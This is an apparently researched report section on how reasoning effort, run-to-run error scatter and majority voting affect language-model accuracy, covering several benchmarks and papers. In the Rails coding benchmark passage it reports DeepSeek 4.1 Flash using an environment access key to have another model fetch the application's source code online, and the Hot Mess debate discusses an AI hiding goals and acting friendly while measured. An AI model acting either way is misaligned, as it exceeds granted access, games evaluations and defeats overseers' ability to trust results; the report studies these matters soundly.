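| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 59.5% | 520 | 8,192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 67.0% | 1,266 | 8,192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 74.0% | 3,330 | 8,192 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 15.5% | 1,841 | 6,144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 21.5% | 5,345 | 6,144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 8.0% | 5,870 | 6,144 |

GPT-6.1 Sol gained 14.5 points, while Gemini fell from 43 right answers at medium effort to 16 at high effort. Both changes are much larger than chance would explain. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of effort depends on how well a model uses the extra reasoning.

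The output limit is a more likely explanation for Gemini's result. At high effort, its average output was within 5% of the limit, so many runs were probably cut off before the model had finished. When a run ended without a usable answer, Lin and colleagues allowed one more request at low effort, but this only raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 16. GPT-6.1 Sol's average output stayed far below its limit. Gemini's drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning misled the model. It better supports the earlier point that high effort is a poor choice under a tight length limit.

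Lin and colleagues also note that GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 40% to 100% on one apparatus and fell from 70% to 50% on another. Each apparatus has only ten questions, so the fall is a difference of two questions and could easily be chance.

### Maximum effort on programming tickets

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested coding agents on Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Each agent tried to add 20 features to an existing application, three times each, at its default effort setting and at the highest one tested.

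| Model | Runs solved out of 60 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 → 32 | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 → 16 | $1.69 → $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 → 17 | $45 → $221 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 6 → 12 | $158 → $782 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 → 19 | $591 → $902 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 7 → 10 | $23 → $33 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 → 10 | $254 → $395 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 → 19 | $548 → $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 → 14 | $175 → $191 |

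GPT-5.6 Luna's gain is far too large to be chance. At its default setting, it spent about three minutes on a run and guessed. At maximum effort, it worked for 19 minutes and ran the test suite five times as often. GPT-6 Astra's gain is probably real too. With 60 runs per setting, the other changes, including Gemini's loss of three, could be chance.

The settings also differed greatly in how much reasoning they added. Kryukov and colleagues found that maximum effort multiplied reasoning tokens per step by about three to eight for OpenAI's models. It added about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and only 3% for Gemini. Gemini's result is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

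The per-ticket results show both consistent and intermittent failures. Claude Fable 5.1 failed the same tickets on the same check at both settings, and took twice as long at maximum effort. Gemini failed at the same places at both settings on 16 of the 20 tickets. Its three lost runs were on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium effort. In these two models, more effort neither caused nor fixed the consistent failures, and the results changed on tickets that were already unreliable. Sun and colleagues point out that run-to-run variation alone can cause such reversals.

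DeepSeek 4.1 Flash initially succeeded in 22 runs at maximum effort. Kryukov and colleagues then discovered that in 14 of those runs, it had used an access key in its environment to have another model search online for the application's source code. The table shows the results after they blocked this method.

### Do current models still get worse?

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that earlier studies relied on older reasoning models and overlooked the differences between them. It attributes those differences to training methods. Models that can keep a long chain of reasoning coherent benefit from longer reasoning on hard problems, while the others do best with short reasoning on both easy and hard problems. The split between Claude and OpenAI models on Gema and colleagues' counting tasks is consistent with training playing a role.

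Several 2026 tests found large gains from more reasoning effort. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents worked through episodes of five tasks each. Under the harder of two conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at its lowest reasoning level and 90% at its highest (20 episodes at each level). In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models whose reasoning grew most also improved most. In the teamwork test described earlier, however, Wu and colleagues found that models that wrote more did not tend to score higher.

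In that teamwork test, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate on initiative tasks also dropped at high effort, which is the best candidate for a real fall in a 2026 model. There were only 28 such tasks, but the model read less of the shared workspace at high effort, which could explain the drop. It mentioned the unassigned problem in 5% of its failed runs at the default setting and in none at high effort. The model missed information it needed, unlike in the counting tasks, where the failures came from being distracted by irrelevant information.

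In these 2026 tests, higher effort often helped current agents substantially on long, practical tasks. None of the tests repeats Gema and colleagues' questions, so they do not show whether current models would still answer 26 when asked to count two games.

### When more reasoning helps, does nothing or harms

More reasoning helps most when the task needs many steps, the model usually fails without them, and it can test its work as it goes. All three conditions hold for GPT-5.6 Luna's programming results. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that length itself does not improve answers, and that extra computation works best when it explores different relevant approaches and there is a reliable way to judge between them.

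Longer reasoning helps little when the model already succeeds nearly every time, as on school arithmetic, or when more thought can't remove the obstacle. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a requirement will check its work against the same misunderstanding. A higher effort setting also helps little if it hardly changes the amount of reasoning, though it can still change the cost. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), where coding agents searched for statistical models, higher effort improved only some measures of quality and most clearly affected resource use.

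Longer reasoning is most likely to lower accuracy when the first answer is usually right, the prompt contains plausible but irrelevant material, and nothing outside the model can confirm the answer. Pasting a long email thread into a chatbot to ask for one date comes close to this. Removing the irrelevant text or adding a few worked examples may help more than changing the effort setting. On the grades task, adding examples removed the effect for three of the four models that showed it in the controlled set-up.

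## Are the errors after long reasoning steady or scattered?

In the 2025 models that researchers have measured most closely, errors were more scattered after long reasoning than after short reasoning, so a rerun was more likely to give a different answer. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not have the same effect, and in two of three models it made errors slightly steadier.

### Bias and variance

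Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, of which A is correct, and three models each answer it ten times.

| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 46% |
| Z | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 80% |

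X and Y are right equally often, but X nearly always makes the same mistake and Y makes a different one each time. To measure this, we can write each answer as four digits, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the first option is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of one run is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

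X's average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). Squared bias is the squared distance from that average to the correct answer, 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. Variance is the average squared distance from each run's answer to that average, here 0.32. The two always add up to the total error. When each run picks a single option, as here, the variance is also the chance that two reruns give different answers.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how models fail:

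error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes on every run and 1 if all the error comes from variation between runs.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. X and Z have the same variance, and their reruns disagree equally often, but Z makes a quarter as many errors, so its error-incoherence is four times as high. If all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its success rate. The Fixed and Scattered systems from the start of this report, both 80% accurate, would have error-incoherence of 0% and 80%, respectively.

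The main results on multiple-choice questions use a different measure of distance. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to give a probability for each option, and scored each run by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. If y is the correct answer, f the probabilities from one run and f̄ their normalised geometric mean over all runs, the split becomes

average of −log f(correct) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f).

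The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The squared-distance version gave qualitatively similar results.

### What Hägele and colleagues tested

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge) and the 2023 set of safety questions that Gema and colleagues used. The models also attempted each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified 30 times. The target was to pass every unit test, and each test counted separately.

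On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set. Some of the measured scatter therefore comes from changes to the prompt and would not appear if someone reran an identical request.

### Three comparisons of length

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned on average. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, and in software repairs that took more actions. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

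Models were also less accurate on the questions that led to long reasoning, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. The pattern may not hold for the hardest tasks. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of AI research agents, hypothesises that variation between runs peaks at the edge of an agent's ability, because runs all succeed on much easier tasks and all fail in the same way on much harder ones. Hägele and colleagues saw something similar in small models they trained to imitate a step-by-step optimisation method. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, but it levelled off sooner in the smallest models, which lost the correct path and got stuck.

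Hägele and colleagues removed the effect of difficulty by comparing runs of the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

Accuracy can stay the same while scatter grows if the wrong answers spread over more options. Suppose five of the 15 shorter runs are right and the other ten all choose B. By the squared-distance measure, error-incoherence is 33%. If five of the 15 longer runs are also right, but the other ten choose B four times and C and D three times each, it is 55%. This can't explain greater scatter on SWE-bench, because a unit test can fail in only one way. There, at a similar overall pass rate, more scatter means that fewer tests had the same result in every longer run.

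Hägele and colleagues also raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, from low to high effort for o3-mini and o4-mini and from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Accuracy improved. Error-incoherence fell slightly for o3-mini and o4-mini, but not for Sonnet 4. The change in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

These results are compatible, because a long run can be a sign that the model is struggling, as with the logic puzzles described earlier. A larger budget lengthens easy runs as well as difficult ones, and may give the model time to recover. For example, error-incoherence might be 30% for a model's shorter runs and 50% for its longer ones at a low budget, and 27% and 46% at a high budget. Errors are then more scattered in the longer runs at both budgets, but the higher budget makes them steadier in both groups.

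Only the budget comparison changes something the user controls. It also gives some support to the idea that reruns agree more at higher effort. With plain answers, the chance that two reruns differ is twice the error rate multiplied by error-incoherence. If both fall, disagreement falls faster than the error rate. For example, if the error rate drops from 30% to 24% and error-incoherence from 50% to 47%, disagreement drops from 30% to about 23%. But a larger share of the remaining error is then steady, and a user can't detect a steady mistake by rerunning the request.

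It is unclear how a budget would make errors steadier, because the companies have not published how their budgets work. Hägele and colleagues think the most likely reason is that models backtrack and correct themselves better. They looked for signs of this by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. The count had no clear relation to how scattered the errors were on GPQA, but on MMLU, questions with more "Waits" had more scattered errors.

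### Averaging removes only the scatter

Hägele and colleagues also measured the effect of combining several answers. They drew 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same.

Probability theory predicts exactly this for independent samples, so the experiment is more a check of the arithmetic than a finding about o4-mini. By the same arithmetic, averaging ten of model Y's answers would cut its variance from 0.74 to 0.074 and its total error from 1.60 to about 0.93. Averaging even an unlimited number of answers would leave an error of 0.86, because Y's average answer is wrong. Averaging also requires separate attempts, so an agent can't use it on an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

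### Does extra thinking just widen the spread?

Several months before this study appeared, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied, and that this alone could explain why accuracy first rises and then falls as the model thinks longer.

Their model treats an answer as a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_π and variance σ_π². The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, centred on the best answer μ_r, with variance σ_r². The expected reward is then

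1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) × exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²))).

If the model's average answer is far from the best one, adding spread helps at first because some answers land near the best one. With too much spread, most answers miss on one side or the other. The expected reward is highest when σ_r² + σ_π² equals the squared distance between the average answer and the best one, where σ_π is the standard deviation of the model's answers. If that distance is 3 and σ_r is 1, the expected reward is 0.004 when the answers have no spread, 0.081 when σ_π is 2.8, and 0.038 when σ_π is 10. If the average answer is already the best one, any extra spread lowers the reward.

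Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea on three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the ending and added the word "Wait". On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

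They also sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero if all the answers are the same and grows as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the smallest model's reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. It then jumped to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, where accuracy was 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model reached with no added "Wait".

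The last pair of figures is hard to reconcile if entropy measures only variation in the model's final answers. With 78.3% of answers correct, an average entropy of 3.0 would require the wrong answers to be spread evenly over about 90,000 alternatives, or about 1,300 if the logarithms are in base 2. The measure probably also includes differences in how the model worded its replies, so the rise in entropy is weaker evidence of scattered answers than it looks.

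Ghosal and colleagues go further and call the early gains in accuracy an illusion caused by randomness rather than better reasoning. Their equation allows for this, but the experiments don't establish it. When a model starts at 82% accuracy, its most frequent answer is already right on most questions, and more spread can only hurt there. On the rest, a more random answer to an arithmetic problem will seldom be the right number. It seems more likely that the first few "Waits" led the model to correct some real mistakes. One could test this by checking whether the most frequent answer changes, since extra spread doesn't move the centre in their equation.

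Repeatedly blocking a model from stopping also differs from raising its effort setting. Hägele and colleagues point out that the inserted "Waits" may not reflect how models overthink naturally.

### The shortest of twenty answers

If long runs are often a sign of trouble, it may pay to prefer short ones. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 answers to each question from four open reasoning models. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest, a random and the longest answer to the same question. These are the averages over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each:

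| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Hassid and colleagues left out answers whose reasoning hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, so cut-off runs did not cause the gap. Long answers were consistently worse than randomly chosen ones. The shortest answers were usually better than random ones, but on each of the three competitions they were worse for one of the four models.

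Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, found similar accuracy in shorter and longer runs. The results may differ partly because they compared the shorter half of runs with the longer half, and the gap between halves is smaller than the gap between the shortest and longest of 20 answers. On GPQA, the gap between the shortest and longest answers was 8 to 13 points. If accuracy falls evenly with length, the gap between halves would be about half of that, or 4 to 7 points. The two studies also tested different models.

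Hassid and colleagues built a method on this result. The system starts several runs at once, stops the rest when the first few have finished, and takes a vote among the finished ones. With three finished runs, this was more accurate than a vote among all the runs for the same number of tokens, and up to a third faster. This doesn't mean that a user should choose a low effort setting, because the comparison is between runs of the same question at the same setting, and harder questions still needed longer reasoning.

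### When the wrong answers agree

Models sometimes settle on one wrong answer rather than scattering their errors. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) drew 20 answers per question and looked at the questions on which the most frequent answer was wrong. The wrong answers to these questions were far more concentrated on one option than they would be if spread evenly, and on many questions they were all identical. The concentration was greater in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

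Shen and Yao picked questions where a wrong answer won the vote, which selected for steady mistakes. They also measured only how much the wrong answers agree with each other, whereas error-incoherence also counts switches between right and wrong. If nine of 20 answers are right and the other 11 all choose B, the wrong answers agree perfectly, but error-incoherence is 45%. Reasoning models could therefore make the same mistake whenever they get a question wrong, but get it wrong only some of the time.

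Shen and Yao also tested whether reasoning changes a model's first answer. Qwen3-8B answered each question once without reasoning and once with it. When its answer without reasoning was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, and 62% of the time on MuSR, a test about short narratives. On material like MuSR, more reasoning often leaves a wrong answer unchanged.

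### From scatter to misalignment

Hägele and colleagues associate steady errors with misalignment, in which an AI consistently pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and scattered errors with industrial accidents. Since errors became more scattered on long tasks, they expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like accidents.

This drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM argues that the paper's original term "incoherence" is misleading because the measure has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A system with a tiny bias and a small variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it almost never fails. RobertM also objects that a steady mistake may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, and that the paper leaves little room for an AI that hides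 its goals.

In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", though the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence".

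Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another author, revised the accompanying blog post and apologised for its sloppy parts, but defended the paper. He replied that an AI with a hidden goal would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. In the comments, RobertM answered a similar argument by saying that such an AI would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. RobertM's point seems right for these experiments. An AI that waits for a better opportunity adds nothing to the bias on a chemistry question, and a steady error on such a question usually reflects a misunderstanding of chemistry. Even a commenter who defended the paper called it "extremely weak evidence" on whether capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

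The two sides also disagree about model size. RobertM reads the results as mixed, but leaning towards larger models making steadier errors. Sohl-Dickstein calls the relationship complex and says only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors steadier. On hard MMLU questions, larger models tended to have higher error-incoherence, and the way it is measured may explain part of this pattern. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time it erred, a rise in its success rate from 20% to 60% would raise its error-incoherence by the same 40 percentage points. The larger models may have been partway to solving those questions.

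The finding about length has held up better, and RobertM says the paper could have reported it honestly. One commenter called it trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes but not to more misalignment. However, bias includes every steady mistake, whatever its cause. If models had given the same wrong answer each time to their hardest questions, error-incoherence would have fallen.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection, to the comparison between runs of the same question. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. The extra scatter would then be a property of the questions, not the models. A long run would still be just as much of a warning to the user, but the objection is another reason not to assume that length itself causes the scatter.

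### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and all the models they tested have successors. The evidence on newer models covers only parts of the question.

In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. At least three-quarters of its failed runs were therefore on cases it passed in another run. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose this variation, so a stronger or weaker one might show less.

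Steady errors also persist. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined about 1,900 poker decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's errors had no single main cause, but when it misapplied its own stated rule, it almost always erred in the same direction.

Length and difficulty may also have less effect on how the newest agents work. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading agents were about equally consistent in how they approached easy, medium and hard tasks, which is different from whether their errors are steady.

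Repeated runs at several effort settings would be more informative. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12 research tasks at three effort levels and found that more effort did not consistently raise or lower the scores. Most tasks had only three runs per level, too few to tell steady errors from scattered ones.

The competition-mathematics results from Sun and colleagues, with ten attempts per problem, allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence, which is the estimated disagreement between reruns divided by twice the error rate. For Kimi K3, it rose from about 40% at low effort to nearly 80% at max. Reruns disagreed only half as often at max, but steady errors fell even faster than scattered ones. For Inkling, error-incoherence fell from about a half to about a quarter. Most of the other models made too few errors at high effort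 for the ratio to mean much. With only 30 problems, even the figures for Kimi K3 and Inkling are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that higher effort reliably makes the remaining errors steadier in current models.

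## Does sampling many answers and choosing one make the result repeatable?

Majority voting makes a result more repeatable when the model gives one answer clearly more often than any other, even if that answer is wrong. Best-of-n can make results more accurate and more repeatable, but only if the checker is good at rejecting wrong answers. With only a few samples, either method can make reruns agree less often than single answers do.

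### Voting on one question

The airline agent described earlier approved the same refund request in three runs out of five. Suppose that 60% is its true approval rate and that the policy entitles the customer to the refund, so p is 0.6. The airline now decides by a vote of n independent runs, where n is odd. The vote is right if more than half of the runs are right, which has probability

v = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2,

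where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Two reruns of the whole vote then agree with probability v² + (1 − v)².

| Runs in the vote | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 | Two votes agree (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

If the policy forbids the refund, the same agent has a p of 0.4. The votes agree exactly as often, but on the wrong decision. Someone who only compared reruns could not tell the two cases apart.

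Even with 25 runs per vote, there is a one in four chance that a second vote reverses the first. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of a single run's lead over 50% accuracy, so halving that lead quadruples the number of runs. If each run has a 51% chance of being right, a vote of 1,001 runs is right only about 74% of the time, and two such votes agree about 61% of the time.

### Many possible answers

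When a question has more than two possible answers, the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can therefore find the right answer even if the model gives it in only 30% of runs, as long as the wrong answers are diverse.

Voting over a few samples can make the result less repeatable before more samples make it more repeatable. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time and gives a different wrong answer on every other run, two single runs are both right or both wrong 68% of the time, mostly because both fail. A vote of five, with ties broken at random, is right 34% of the time, and two such votes are both right or both wrong only 55% of the time. With 25 samples, the vote is right 97% of the time and agreement rises to 95%. A small vote can reduce repeatability by turning a consistent failure into an occasional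 success, as a higher effort setting can.

Voting needs many more samples when two answers are nearly tied. If the right answer has a 40% share, one wrong answer has 35%, and the rest are too scattered to win, a vote of 25 samples is right about 61% of the time. With 100 samples it is right about 72% of the time, and with 1,000 about 97%. Two votes of 25 return the same answer about 53% of the time, compared with 28% for two single runs, because even a small vote eliminates the scattered answers.

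Xiao (2026), in *Route-Verify-Vote*, ran a Qwen model 16 times on 1,000 reasoning questions, each with four options, any number of which could be right. On average, two runs gave different answers to 214 questions, and all 16 runs agreed on 457. A vote over the 16 runs raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.6%.

Xiao then drew 16 more samples for each of the 201 questions on which the top two answers were within six votes of each other. The winner changed on 33 of them, and on 29 of those the lead had been two votes or fewer. Doubling the sample therefore changed about 3% of the 1,000 results, whereas single runs differed on 21%. Two separate 16-run votes would disagree more often than 3%, because the enlarged vote still included the first 16 samples. When two answers are equally likely, doubling the sample changes the winner about a quarter of the time, but separate votes differ half the time.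 Separate votes may therefore have disagreed on closer to 7% of the questions.

### When the samples share an error

A model's average accuracy on a test doesn't show how much voting will help. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, the most common of 25 sampled answers is right at least about 85% of the time. Voting changes nothing if the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and makes the same mistakes on the rest. With enough samples, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

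Early results with self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, already showed this limit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a vote among 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%. If the model had had a 56.5% chance of answering each question correctly, the vote would have been right at least 80% of the time, and more often if the wrong answers varied. The actual score was lower, so on many of the questions the vote missed, the answer the model gives most often was probably wrong.

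Samples can also share an error that changes from one rerun to the next. Suppose a system searches the web once per request, draws 25 answers from the page it finds, and takes a majority vote. In 80% of requests it finds a good page, and each answer is right with probability 0.9. In the other 20% it finds a misleading page, and each answer is right with probability 0.1. A single answer is right 74% of the time. If the 25 answers were independent, the vote would be right more than 99% of the time, but because they share a page, it is right only 80% of the time. Two reruns agree 68% of the time. More votes cannot raise that figure because the variation comes from the search. To raise it, the system would have to repeat the search for each sample.

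Voting among a few answers often achieves little. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on 30 items from legal documents, with 12 identical requests per item, and calculated the result of every possible three-answer vote. Voting changed average accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. On another 93 items, where the three answers came from different test conditions, the results included a gain of 0.36 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and a loss of 1.02 points for a model called Jev.

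Such small changes follow from the arithmetic of a three-way vote. If there are two possible answers and a single answer is right with probability p, the vote is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises accuracy by 9.6 points when p is 0.79, lowers it by the same amount when p is 0.21, and doesn't change it when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. A test with as many items below 50% as above it will show almost no net gain, even though voting makes the result on most unsettled items more repeatable.

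### How much steadier votes are in practice

In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran three small reasoning models on seven mathematics tests with three random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy over the tests, followed by its standard deviation across seeds. Best-of-six used a reward model to choose one of six answers.

| Model | One answer | Vote of six | Best of six |
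|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% ± 0.71 | 68.9% ± 0.26 | 63.4% ± 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% ± 0.62 | 68.0% ± 0.27 | 65.3% ± 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.4% ± 0.80 | 66.2% ± 0.42 | 64.3% ± 0.76 |

Voting cut the spread by roughly half or more for all three models, while best-of-six hardly reduced it. Disagreement between reruns is roughly proportional to the square of the spread, so by these figures voting reduced disagreement by about 70% to 90%. Three seeds are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is the same in every row.

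Voting also tends to help when language models judge other texts. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three ratings by the same model matched human judgements better than a single rating did on average. Turning off random sampling removed the variation in ratings but lowered accuracy, so voting was the better remedy.

However, a majority vote can vary more from run to run than the steadiest model in it. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had three models judge 200 proofs by majority vote and repeated the procedure four times. The majority verdict's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the steadiest single judge, Gemma, and 2.4 for the least steady, DeepSeek. One hosting company served about 93% of the Gemma requests, while ten companies shared the DeepSeek requests, so some of the variation may have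 come from differences between hosts.

Models that reason at length may gain less from voting. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) drew 200 samples per model on science and mathematics questions and compared votes over one, three, eight and 16 samples. Accuracy varied least for models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and extra votes barely improved it. The paper's explanation is that these models have fewer plausible continuations at each step, so their samples differ less.

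### The contrary result in ReasonBENCH

ReasonBENCH, the study of ten reasoning strategies described earlier, seems to contradict these results. Potamitis and colleagues gave self-consistency a run-noise score of 8.11, the highest of the ten.

The paper's appendix defines run noise in two steps. The first converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the mean of all scores on that benchmark and dividing by their standard deviation. The second calculates the variance of each strategy's z-scores on each benchmark and averages it over the benchmarks. The measure is therefore relative. If all ten strategies score about the same on a benchmark, small variation in one strategy's scores counts as a lot of noise.

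The published figures don't fit this definition. The z-scores on a benchmark have a total variance of 1, which includes the differences between strategies, so the run noise of the ten strategies should average no more than about 1, but the published average is about 3.2. Elsewhere in the appendix, the noisiest and steadiest strategies differ by only 0.038. The main results must use a different scale or formula, which makes the ranking hard to interpret.

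The confidence intervals in the same study suggest the opposite ranking. Self-consistency had a narrower interval than a single step-by-step answer with both the original and the improved prompts. With the original prompts, self-consistency averaged 0.228 (interval 0.21 to 0.24), and a single step-by-step answer averaged 0.276 (0.25 to 0.30). In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the standard deviation for self-consistency was 14% of its average score, compared with 38% for a single step-by-step answer.

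Some of the ReasonBENCH tasks are also poorly suited to voting. A number puzzle can have several correct expressions, which may split the vote if the software treats them as different answers. Two sonnets will almost never match word for word, and two programs rarely will, so a vote on the text usually has no majority. ReasonBENCH is therefore weak evidence against voting on questions with one short answer, but it does give reason for caution about voting on tasks with many possible correct answers.

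Self-consistency had the steadiest cost of the strategies in the cost comparison. A typical run's cost differed from the average by 0.8%, compared with 4.5% for a single step-by-step answer. Differences in length between samples partly cancel out, so the total cost is easier to predict, although it was about five times that of a single answer.

### Stopping early and rewriting the question

A fixed number of votes wastes samples on easy questions, so several methods from 2026 draw more samples only where the answers disagree. Xiao started with 32 samples per question and added 32 at a time, up to 512, until the leading answer was at least 12 votes ahead. This raised accuracy from 75.9%, with 32 samples on every question, to 77.3%. Giving every question 512 samples instead of 128 added only 0.3 points, which suggests that most of the remaining errors were consistent across samples.

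Lin and colleagues' method stops sampling much sooner. It draws two answers and returns the shared answer if they match. If they differ, it draws two more and checks those the same way. If the second pair also differs, the model rewrites the problem in simpler words and solves the new version once.

Stopping on agreement is efficient. Two answers match with probability Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the chance of answer a. With two possible answers, a matching pair is right with probability

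p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which is 69% when p is 0.6. Drawing pairs until one matches takes 3.8 samples on average and is about as accurate and repeatable as a vote of five. At p = 0.4, it is wrong 69% of the time.

Rewriting the problem helps because a model whose answers keep differing may have misread it. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B's first pair of answers matched on 55% of problems, and neither the first nor the second pair matched on 36%. On that 36%, a vote among six answers was right only 4.1% of the time, while rewriting the problem and solving it once was right 27.8% of the time. Where the first pair had matched, rewriting did worse than voting (61.1% against 65.4%), sometimes because the shorter version of the problem left out a condition.

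The whole method raised Qwen3-8B's average over the seven tests to 75.8%, compared with 68.9% for a vote of six, and used about half as many tokens as the vote. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may account for some of this gain. Doubling the limit raised a single answer's accuracy from 61.3% to 76.2% and reduced the method's lead over voting from 6.9 points to 4.2. Many of the disagreements under the tighter limit may have come from unfinished reasoning.

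The method was more accurate than plain voting but less repeatable. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.43 to 0.68 points, between those of a vote and a single answer. This is expected because the problems with the most disagreement end with a single unrepeated solution. The method also doesn't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. On OlympiadBench, more than a third of the answers were wrong on problems where the first pair had matched.

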